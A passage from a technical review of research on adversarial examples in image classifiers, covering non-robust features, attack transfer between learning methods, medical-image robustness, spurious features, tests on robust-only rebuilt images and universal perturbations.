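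Labels cannot have made these encoders vulnerable to attack, because only the classifier on top learned from labels. But the study measured accuracy under attack and did not isolate features, so the attacks may have exploited either non-robust features that the encoders learned without labels or bugs of the kind Nakkiran described.

### Transfer between learning methods

If each learning method has its own non-robust features, attacks should rarely transfer between methods. Ang Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 4/255. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

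They also attacked a single network through two different losses and found that raising one had little effect on the other. This is weaker evidence, because both attacks used the same network and features. Classification accuracy was 78.5% without an attack, and attacking the contrastive loss lowered it only to 70.3%. Pushing the image's representation as far as possible from its original value lowered it to 33.2%, and attacking the ordinary classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The contrastive attack evidently did little damage because it didn't target classification. The team accept that the separation between methods is not absolute.

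Stronger attacks do transfer between learning methods. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce perturbations, limited to 10/255, that move an image's internal features in a self-supervised network away from their original values. The generator never used the network under attack. Perturbations based on DINO, an earlier relative of DINO-v2, changed a supervised ResNet-50's answers on 57.6% of ImageNet images, and those based on a masked-modelling network changed them on 78.1%. The same attack based on a supervised vision transformer did worse against every network they tried, which is the opposite of what one would expect if non-robust features were specific to one learning method.

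However, these perturbations may affect more than non-robust features. The limit on their size is 2.5 times the limit in the 2023 tests, and any change of answer counts as a success, even if it comes from general disruption. When Wu and colleagues combined the two self-supervised networks, the attack also fooled six adversarially trained networks, on 52.5% to 89.1% of images. They suggest that the attack also destroys features that robust networks rely on.

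Attacks can also fail to transfer between networks with the same original training. CLIP is an encoder trained on images paired with captions, and several teams have made adversarially trained versions of it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks on the standard version hardly affected question-answering systems built on the robust versions, while attacks on one robust version transferred better to the others. Some of this is expected, because the robust versions learned to withstand small perturbations. Still, poor transfer between two networks is not enough to show that their non-robust features come from different learning methods.

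### Training on robust features alone

The 2023 paper also challenges the claim that robust features are enough to make a network robust. The team trained encoders on a robust version of CIFAR-10 with each self-supervised method and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% for contrastive learning, 2.7% for masked modelling and 2.5% for diffusion. Encoders trained on ordinary images scored 0.2%, 2.3% and 3.4% respectively, so training on the robust images brought almost no benefit.

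The paper's results for supervised networks changed between versions. An earlier version reported that a network trained on the robust dataset scored 15.7% under PGD at an L2 limit of 0.5 but only 3.7% under AutoAttack, and concluded that the robustness found in 2019 could have appeared only because the attacks were weak. In the latest version, the AutoAttack figure is 18.9%, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD at the same limit, though they used a larger network. At an L-infinity limit of 4/255, PGD gives 14.4% and AutoAttack 12.4%, so the choice of attack now makes little difference.

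Data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering images during training, makes a much larger one. The latest version includes this comparison of supervised networks trained on the robust dataset, with both attacks by AutoAttack:

| Random changes during training | No attack | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Flips | 79.8% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| Crops | 80.3% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
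| Flips and crops | 81.8% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.5% | 20.8% | 12.8% |

Tsilivis and colleagues found almost no robustness in networks trained on the 2019 dataset, probably in part because they used no augmentation. The dataset gives supervised networks some real robustness, though far less than the 70.9% that adversarial training gave in 2019 at the same L2 limit.

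Ang Li and colleagues infer from the low scores that the supposedly robust features are non-robust across learning methods. This inference follows easily from their definition, which measures a feature's robustness by attacking an encoder trained on it in the standard way. The low scores may instead come from non-robust features that remain in the robust dataset, which is how Crawford and colleagues explain the missing robustness. Self-supervised encoders may pick up even more fragile patterns, since they learn from everything in the rebuilt images, including leftover details that do not predict the label.

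## Non-robust features in medical images

The experiments described so far mainly used photographs of everyday things such as animals and vehicles. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, published in April 2026, reports a random-target experiment on five medical tasks. It also compares standard and adversarially trained networks on degraded images, which tests whether relying on robust features helps when conditions change.

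### Five medical tasks

The tasks come from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, used here at 32 by 32 pixels. The team perturbed and relabelled the training images as in the 2019 experiment, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and 100 steps of PGD. All networks started from random weights, so they could not use features learned from other images.

Networks trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary test images well above chance in all five tasks. For comparison, the table gives the chance level for each task and the scores of adversarially trained networks. All scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so a network that always gives the most common diagnosis scores no better than chance.

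| Task | Images | Classes | Chance | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Bowel tissue under a microscope | 9 | 11.1% | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 2 | 50% | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OCTMNIST | Scans of the retina | 4 | 25% | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT scans | 11 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 2 | 50% | 74.8% | 64.8% |

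The BreastMNIST result is surprising because the task has only 546 training images, and in the theory of Kumano and colleagues, perturbations outweigh the images they are added to only with enough data.

The team used AutoAttack to attack the networks trained on relabelled images, and their balanced accuracy fell to 0% in every task. This confirms that an attacker can overturn whatever the networks learned. It does not rule out leakage from robust features, because standard networks had every robust feature available and also scored 0%, apart from a single BreastMNIST image. Leakage matters most for the two-class tasks, since a leaked feature alone gave 90% accuracy in the two-class worked example.

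The team also repeated the experiment with a limit of 8/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images did slightly better in some tasks and clearly worse in others, but stayed well above chance. The adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate in every task. The finding therefore does not depend on the exact limit.

### Ordinary and corrupted test images

The adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the standard ones on ordinary test images but markedly more accurate on corrupted images. The team concluded that non-robust features raise accuracy under familiar conditions and lower it when conditions change.

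The corrupted images came from *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), a benchmark that simulates faults that occur when people take or process medical images. Each fault has five levels of severity, and which faults are applied depends on the type of image. Tissue slides get blur, stain deposits, air bubbles and changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. X-rays and CT scans get blur, four kinds of noise and changes in brightness and contrast. Ultrasound images get speckle noise, motion blur, lower contrast and changes in brightness. All of these image types also get JPEG compression and pixelation.

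These faults can make standard networks much less accurate. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, estimated how often two standard networks still classify a PathMNIST image correctly after a random corruption of a given kind. One of them, a ResNet-18, was 90.7% accurate on uncorrupted images.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
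| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Out of focus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The adversarially trained network in the April study scored 76.1% on clean PathMNIST images. If the two studies are roughly comparable, it could do much better than a standard network under motion blur, but hardly any better under darkening or changed saturation, where a standard network still scores about 77%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different networks and different measures of accuracy.

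Adversarial training does not protect medical classifiers from every change in image quality. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, trained networks on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, then changed the contrast of the test images. Networks with adversarial training alone were still sensitive to the change, as were standard networks. Adding images with altered contrast to the adversarial training made the networks much less sensitive. A network can therefore perform better on average over many corruptions and still be sensitive to one of them.

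Training on corrupted images also helps without adversarial training. Di Salvo and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and found that training on the benchmark's own corruptions raised it by an average of 9.2 points on corrupted images. The gain was 4.0 points when they tested each network only on categories of corruption it had not seen in training.

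### Small perturbations as a special case

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial perturbations are one special case of a change from the training conditions. A network learns whatever correlations predict the label in its training data, including superficial ones, and fails when fog, a new camera or an attacker breaks those correlations. Adversarial examples are the worst case among small changes, so on this view researchers should expect them in any network that makes errors on noisy images.

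The last step has a quantitative basis in the work of Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a linear classifier gets an image right, but errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies made by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The L2 distance from the image to the nearest error is then exactly

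distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a fraction μ of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks came close to this formula. Rare errors in heavy noise are therefore enough to predict errors very close to the original image.

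Gilmer and Hendrycks pointed out that adversarial training doesn't reduce all failures under changed conditions, as it should if they all had the same cause. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) provided the results they used. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made networks more robust to high-frequency changes, which vary from pixel to pixel, and less robust to low-frequency ones, which vary gradually across the image. It helped with noise and many kinds of blur but lowered accuracy with fog and altered contrast. Gilmer and Hendrycks cite a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% for fog, but Yin and colleagues give these figures for the most severe change in contrast.

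Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that adversarially trained networks have merely switched to other superficial patterns and are not robust in general. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that networks should withstand far more than small perturbations. They added that most researchers had attributed errors on noisy images to faults in the network rather than to useful features in the data.

Frequency explains only part of the pattern. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a standard network.

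The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the size of the perturbations used. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) tested ResNet-18s on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A standard network scored 74.5%, one trained against perturbations of 1/255 scored 82.7%, and one trained against the usual 8/255 scored 73.8%. Training with larger perturbations lowers accuracy on clean images, which cancels the gain on corrupted ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to at most 48.4%. The advantage in the MedMNIST study may therefore depend on its perturbation limit of 4/255 and on the type of image.

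### Backgrounds and other spurious features

A spurious feature, such as a water background in photographs of ducks, predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection to that label. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, NeurIPS 2022) found that adversarial training can make networks rely more on such features.

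They first analysed linear regression on normally distributed data, where the loss under attack is

(1 − 2/π) · s² + ( √(2/π) · s + ε · size of the weights )²

Here, s is the typical size of the prediction error without an attack. For L2 attacks, the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. One weight of 1 has size 1, but two weights of ½ have size of about 0.71, so splitting the weight between a core feature and a correlated spurious one reduces the damage. For L-infinity attacks, the size is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases.

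Suppose every training image has an object coordinate and a background coordinate, both equal to the label y, which is +1 or −1. If a linear classifier uses only the object, a perturbation of size 1 is enough to reach the point where its answer changes. If it weights both coordinates equally, an L2 attacker must change both, which takes a perturbation of size √2, or about 1.41. An L-infinity attacker still needs only size 1, because L-infinity size is the largest change to any one coordinate.

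That changes if the background coordinate is larger, say 3y. The L-infinity attacker then needs a perturbation of size 2 to fool a classifier with equal weights, and size 3 to fool one that uses only the background. The background-only classifier is the hardest to attack, but it ignores the object and misclassifies every duck on land.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each type of perturbation limit. One test used ImageNet-9, in which the object from one photograph is placed on the background of another. They compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on backgrounds from a random class. With random-class backgrounds, accuracy fell by a relative 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations of size 5.

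Nine of the ten L2 networks had a larger drop in percentage points than the standard networks, but only five of the ten L-infinity networks did. In Waterbirds, a dataset where 95% of training images show land birds on land or water birds on water, all ten L2 networks and six of the L-infinity ones had a larger gap between usual and unusual backgrounds. The evidence is therefore strong for L2 training and mixed for L-infinity training, much as the theory predicts.

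The team also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs. The networks' accuracy there was a roughly constant fraction of their ordinary accuracy, with or without adversarial training. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, the fraction was lower for adversarially trained networks than for the others. The corruptions in ImageNet-C keep objects in their original settings, such as a duck on water, while ObjectNet breaks the usual link between object and setting.

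A spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. Networks trained on these images were more accurate under attack when the link between tint and class was stronger, if the test images had the same link.

Adversarial training does not always increase reliance on spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. When the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, training on small L-infinity perturbations often reduced reliance on it. When the correlation was strong, this happened only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly. Training on L2 perturbations had no consistent benefit. The experiments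 used only artificial data, because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images.

### Robust features and medical relevance

The corruptions in MedMNIST-C resemble those in ImageNet-C. They affect healthy and diseased cases alike, so they leave most spurious correlations in place. Higher accuracy on the corrupted images shows that a network can handle poorer image quality, but not that it has learned the signs of disease.

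Testing on a different set of patients is more demanding. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained networks on about 191,000 chest X-rays from one dataset and tested them on 22,433 from another. Ordinary adversarial training gave worse results than standard training. Adversarially trained networks with separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images performed almost as well as the standard network, but were slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

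The robust networks seemed to rely on more medically relevant parts of the images. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most affected each network's loss, from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the standard network, 2.20 after ordinary adversarial training and 2.69 with separate normalisation. But features that looked more meaningful to the radiologists did not make the diagnoses more reliable on new patients.

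A robust feature can still be the wrong one to use. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that a classifier can learn to detect this treatment instead of the disease. A change of 4/255 per pixel is unlikely to hide the tube, so adversarial training is unlikely to stop the classifier from relying on it. But a classifier that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated and who most need a diagnosis.

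A non-robust feature can also be a real sign of disease, because some signs are faint. Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training can make a network miss small details that distinguish one condition from another. Testing whether a feature withstands a chosen set of perturbations doesn't show whether it is a sign of the disease, which is a medical question.

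## Testing trained networks on robust-only images

Most of the experiments so far trained new networks on altered pictures. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, instead trained their networks and changed only the test pictures.

### The test sets and the four networks

The team rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set ten times, once using a standard network and nine times using networks adversarially trained against L2 perturbations of up to ε, with ε ranging from 1/256 to 1. They followed the 2019 procedure, which changes a random starting picture until the chosen network represents it almost the same way as the target picture. Pictures rebuilt with a standard or barely robust network look like their starting pictures, while more robust networks produce pictures that look more like their targets. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*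 (2019) shows the same contrast on ImageNet.

The team tested four networks on every set:

- The **standard** network learned from ordinary pictures.
- The **robust** network learned by adversarial training with ε = 1/2.
- The **random-target** network learned from a dataset like the 2019 one with random targets, except that each training picture appeared ten times, once for each target class.
- The **fixed-target** network learned from a dataset like the 2019 one with fixed targets, so any robust features it learned are misleading on ordinary pictures.

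| Test pictures | Standard | Robust | Random-target | Fixed-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 86.5% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network | 58.3% | 9.9% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/256 | 77.3% | 10.0% | 35.1% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/128 | 81.4% | 10.0% | 26.1% | 14.6% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/64 | 82.2% | 10.0% | 27.2% | 16.6% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% | 26.2% | 11.3% |
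| Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/8 | 79.0% | 44.5% | 22.6% | 11.0% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 21.4% | 13.2% |

The standard network scored 58.3% on pictures rebuilt from another standard network, although about nine in ten of them visibly show an object of the wrong class. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the pictures came from a slightly robust network (ε = 1/32) and fell to 56.3% at ε = 1. The pattern was the same when the team retrained the network from different starting weights. They interpret each score as a measure of how much the tested network's features overlap with those of the network that produced the pictures. On that interpretation, a standard network shares more features with a slightly robust network than with another standard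 one.

Most of the rise, 19 points, comes at the smallest step, from a standard source network to one with ε = 1/256. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by about a fiftieth of one brightness step, and it is hard to see how resisting it could change a network's features much. A similar jump occurs on a second dataset, so it is probably not an accident of one network. Testing several source networks at each ε would show how much the scores vary.

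The robust network did no better than chance (10%) on images from standard and barely robust networks. It did best on images from a network as robust as itself. On the more robust sets, the random-target network lost about half its accuracy, and the fixed-target network came close to chance.

The fixed-target network was also more accurate on pictures rebuilt from a standard network (31.8%) than on ordinary ones (21.9%), which the feature account can explain. In an ordinary picture, the visible object pushes the network toward the next class in the list, which is wrong. In a rebuilt picture, the visible object comes from a random starting picture, so it doesn't push the network toward the same wrong answer every time.

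### Scores that the construction guarantees

The robust network's 86.5% on the ε = 1/2 set equals its accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is expected if the team tested the same network they used to rebuild the set, because a network gives the same answer to pictures with the same representation. In that case, the 86.5% confirms that the matching worked but is not evidence about features. Its scores of 70.5% on the ε = 1/4 set and 70.0% on the ε = 1 set are more informative because other networks produced those pictures.

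The 9.9% score is also nearly guaranteed. A robust network barely responds to the faint changes that turn a starting picture into one rebuilt from a standard network. It therefore labels the rebuilt picture as it would the starting picture, whose class matches the target's one time in ten. The score confirms only that the network resists small changes, which it was trained to do.

### Small parts of robust patterns

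Springer and his co-authors wanted to know what non-robust features respond to. They distinguish a feature from the pattern in the picture that it responds to, because two features can respond to the same pattern. They propose three types of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat.
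- Type C features are non-robust and respond to accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with the robust patterns.

They claim that standard networks learn many Type B features, so robust and non-robust features are entangled. An attacker can alter the texture of a dog's nose without altering the dog's outline. The perturbation looks like noise to a person, although it changes a real part of the dog.

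The rebuilt test sets can be used to check this. If all non-robust features were of Type C, rebuilding a picture from a robust network would leave those features as random as they were in the starting picture. The random-target network would then score 10%, and the fixed-target network would score less than 10%, because any robust features it had learned would point to the next class. On the sets from ε = 1/16 upwards, the random-target network scored 21 to 23% and the fixed-target network scored 11 to 14%.

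Robust feature leakage could explain the random-target score, so the argument depends on the fixed-target network, which beat chance by 1 to 4 points. The sampling error on 10,000 test pictures is only about 0.3 points, but each score comes from a single trained network, and random variation between training runs could easily shift the score on such unfamiliar pictures by a few points. Springer and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound because, they argue, misleading robust features reduce it. Counting how often the network gave the next class, as Ilyas and colleagues did in 2019, would show whether those features have this effect.

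The score could also exceed chance without any entanglement, because the procedure probably copies some of the robust networks' fragile features into the images, as it did in 2019.

A low score does not rule out entanglement either, as a change to the worked example shows. In the original example, the 400 weak coordinates are of Type C because, for a given label, they are unrelated to the strong one. If 40 of them were instead parts of the strong pattern, copying the strong coordinate from a target would also copy those 40. A classifier that uses only the weak coordinates would then score 61.7% if each of the other 360 came from a different random example, but 50.3% if all 360 came from one starting example, because that example's features outweigh the 40. The starting pictures could hide entanglement on CIFAR-10 in the same way.

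Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, have another explanation for why perturbations look meaningless. A network can represent more features than it has units if the features share directions among its internal values, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has the direction fᵢ, activating it by an amount aᵢ also appears to activate feature j by

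aᵢ · ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a dog feature, and the small effects add up even if none of those features has anything to do with dogs.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that represents 100 features with 20 units. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks they compared closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the network trained without it. Their evidence from a ResNet-18 is indirect, because nobody can yet vary superposition in a real network and see whether its vulnerability changes. On their account, a perturbation towards "dog" may consist of patterns that real dogs lack. Robust-only pictures of dogs might then contain little that a network trained on such perturbations can use, so the low CIFAR-10 scores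 are about as consistent with superposition as with entanglement.

### ImageNet-9

The team repeated the experiment on ImageNet-9, which has the same nine groups as Restricted ImageNet but with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They used smaller networks and trained the robust network with ε = 1.

| Test pictures | Standard | Robust | Random-target | Fixed-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 82.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
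| Rebuilt from a standard network | 51.9% | 41.9% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | 76.3% | 44.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | 63.4% | 49.0% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | 54.6% | 51.7% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1 | 47.2% | 56.0% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

These figures come from the paper's full table. A shorter table lists 44.1% and 46.1% for the robust network on the first two rebuilt sets, apparently because the values were copied from the wrong columns.

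The fixed-target network scored 22 to 24% on the robust-only sets. If chance were 11%, as Springer and colleagues state, this would be much better evidence for entanglement than the CIFAR-10 result. That figure assumes that the nine groups are equal in size or that the network has no preferred answer. More than half of the source classes are dogs, and the frog group has only three classes, so the training set of about 200,000 pictures cannot be evenly divided among the groups.

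If the test set has the same proportions, a random starting picture belongs to the target's group 37% of the time. This would explain why the robust network scored 41.9% on pictures rebuilt from a standard network. Like the robust CIFAR-10 network, it was probably just classifying the starting picture.

A network could also reach the fixed-target score without using the picture. If it answered "dog" a third of the time at random and spread its other answers evenly, it would score 23%. The fixed-target network had no obvious reason to answer "dog" more often, since its most common training label was probably "cat", but networks can be oddly biased on unfamiliar pictures. Averaging the accuracy over the nine groups would show whether this happened. Until someone does this, the ImageNet-9 result adds little evidence for entanglement.

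The robust network's 56.0% at ε = 1 is also far below its 82.9% on ordinary pictures, while the corresponding CIFAR-10 figures were equal. A different network may have produced the set, or the rebuilding may have stopped too early. With steps of fixed length, the settings let a picture move an L2 distance of at most 20 on either dataset (400 steps of 0.05 or 200 steps of 0.1). ImageNet-9 pictures have four times as many pixel values, so moving the same distance changes each value half as much. Many of the rebuilt pictures may therefore still contain much of their starting pictures.

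### Whether a standard network uses robust features

The 2019 robust dataset did not show whether standard networks ignore robust features or use them alongside non-robust ones. The standard network scored 69.2% on the CIFAR-10 set for ε = 1/2, which is evidence that it can use robust features.

Part of that score may come from non-robust features that ended up in the pictures along with the robust ones. The networks trained on perturbations give a rough idea of how much. On this set, the random-target and fixed-target networks each kept about 36% of the lead over chance that they had on ordinary pictures, while the standard network kept 70%, so non-robust features are unlikely to account for the whole score.

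Two other problems probably make the score too low. Rebuilt pictures are unlike anything in the training data, and what remains of the starting picture usually points to a wrong class. Both problems also make it harder to explain why the score falls from 83.7% at ε = 1/32 to 56.3% at ε = 1. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore some features that standard networks use. But the pictures from those networks may also differ more from the standard network's training data. Because the score depends so much on the source network, no single figure gives a standard network's accuracy on robust features.

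The network's 69.2% accuracy on robust-only images also doesn't show that it needs robust features on ordinary photographs. It got 58.3% right on pictures rebuilt from a standard network, where the visible object usually doesn't match the label and only faint patterns indicate it. Either kind of feature alone can therefore be enough to classify more than half of the pictures correctly. As with the OR circuit from the first section, testing one kind alone cannot show which matters more when both are present.

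Simple controls could address some of these doubts. Researchers could start from another picture of the target's own class, which would keep the strange look but remove the conflict with the starting picture. Any remaining drop in accuracy would then be due mainly to unfamiliarity. They could also measure the conflict directly by counting how often the network predicts the starting picture's class. Repeating the test with source networks that have different seeds and architectures would show whether a score reflects robust features in general or the features of one network. To find out whether the network needs robust features, researchers have to remove them from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy falls.

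### Features shared with slightly robust networks

Two networks can respond alike to ordinary photographs without sharing features. *a better index of similarity*, an article on the researcher Haydn Jones's website, gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Rebuilding a cat from the tail network, starting from a toucan, produces a toucan with a cat's tail, which the ear network does not recognise as a cat. Across nine ImageNet designs, similarity averaged 0.67 out of 1 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on rebuilt ones. Similarity rose as the network used for rebuilding became more robust, even when the other network was standard.

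In a second paper, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (NeurIPS 2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested twelve trained ImageNet networks in a similar way. They paired each of 990 starting photographs with each of ten target photographs, and perturbed the starting photograph by up to 16/255 per pixel until a ResNet-50 represented it like the target. They then showed the 9,900 resulting images to the other networks and measured how close each network's representation of an image was to its representation of the target. The table gives the average cosine similarity for five of the twelve networks, with one column for each ε used to train the ResNet-50.

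| Tested network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

For all twelve networks, similarity peaked between ε = 0.1 and ε = 1. The team concluded that a slightly robust network shares features with every standard network they tested, while standard networks share few with one another. Only comparisons within a row are reliable, because some networks give similar representations even to unrelated photographs. Similarity may also fall at ε = 5 because a change of 16/255 is too small to move a very robust network's representation all the way to the target, rather than because the networks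 share fewer features.

Attacks aimed at a chosen class showed the same advantage. With the best loss function and the same limit, VGG16 gave the target class for 40.0% of the examples made for a standard ResNet-50 and 78.8% of those made for a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 0.1. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 33.4% for ViT and from 0.4% to 11.2% for CLIP.

Shared features are a plausible reason for this. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* finds that adversarial examples transfer more easily between vision networks with more similar representations. But *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes the advantage to a balance between the smoothness of the source network and the similarity of its gradients to those of the attacked network. An attack on a smooth network may transfer well simply because it depends less on that network's fine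 details. If so, smoothness may also make the pictures rebuilt from slightly robust networks easier for other networks to classify, and may account for part of the 83.7% at ε = 1/32.

Adversarial examples made for more robust networks do not reliably transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and attacked other networks with examples made for each pick. The correlations between robustness and transfer were between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and because all ten were defended, the comparison does not test whether going from no robustness to a little affects transfer.

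### Other networks and people as judges

Later studies added some of the missing controls. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from white noise, which contains no object of the wrong class. They kept a rebuilt picture only if it matched the target far more closely than random pairs of training pictures match each other, and if the source network gave it the same class as the target.

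They showed each network's pictures to more than two dozen other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise pictures that matched the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. They recognised pictures from adversarially trained networks more often, and so did people. Training networks with random perturbations of the same size did not make their pictures easier for people to recognise, so the benefit does not come from just any noise in training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the degree of robustness did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the pictures.

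Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of individual networks' peculiarities. This supports the claim that robust networks share more features with other networks, but does not show that those features have fragile parts. People still recognised the late-layer pictures from every network less well than natural photographs.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched only among the outputs of an image generator trained on natural pictures, which reduced the problem of unfamiliar pictures. They looked for pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference picture at a chosen layer of the network but barely change the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup". Twenty-five people and a range of other networks then sorted these pictures into twelve categories.

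Pictures from a ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations were easier to recognise than those from a standard one, but the advantage shrank when the team maximised the difference at a deeper layer, because the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. Pictures from a network trained against L-infinity perturbations did not become harder to recognise when other networks of that kind judged them. Whether a picture counts as having only robust features therefore depends on the layer that researchers match, the perturbations used in training, and ε.

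A network can also score poorly on robust-only pictures because of its final classifier. Klabunde and colleagues studied ImageNet networks trained at ε = 3, which have similar representations but often disagree about ordinary photographs. They froze each network's representation and trained a new linear classifier on it. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more often, so networks can evidently compute similar features and weight them differently. If a network fails on robust-only pictures, retraining its final classifier on them would show whether its representation still contains the information needed to classify them, but not whether the original classifier used that information.

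## Giving a network the perturbation without the image

Researchers can also give a trained network an image, a perturbation, and their sum as separate inputs. If the output for the sum resembles the output for the perturbation alone, the perturbation seems to carry features of its own rather than merely disturbing those of the image. The test suits universal perturbations best, because they don't depend on any one image.

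### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a network's answer on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a pattern v, within a chosen size limit, for which

share of images x where answer(x + v) differs from answer(x) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. They computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity limit of 10/255, and added them to 50,000 other images. A single pattern changed the answer on 78 to 94% of these, depending on the network. The patterns in *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) changed 83 to 93% of the answers of three vision transformers at the same limit.

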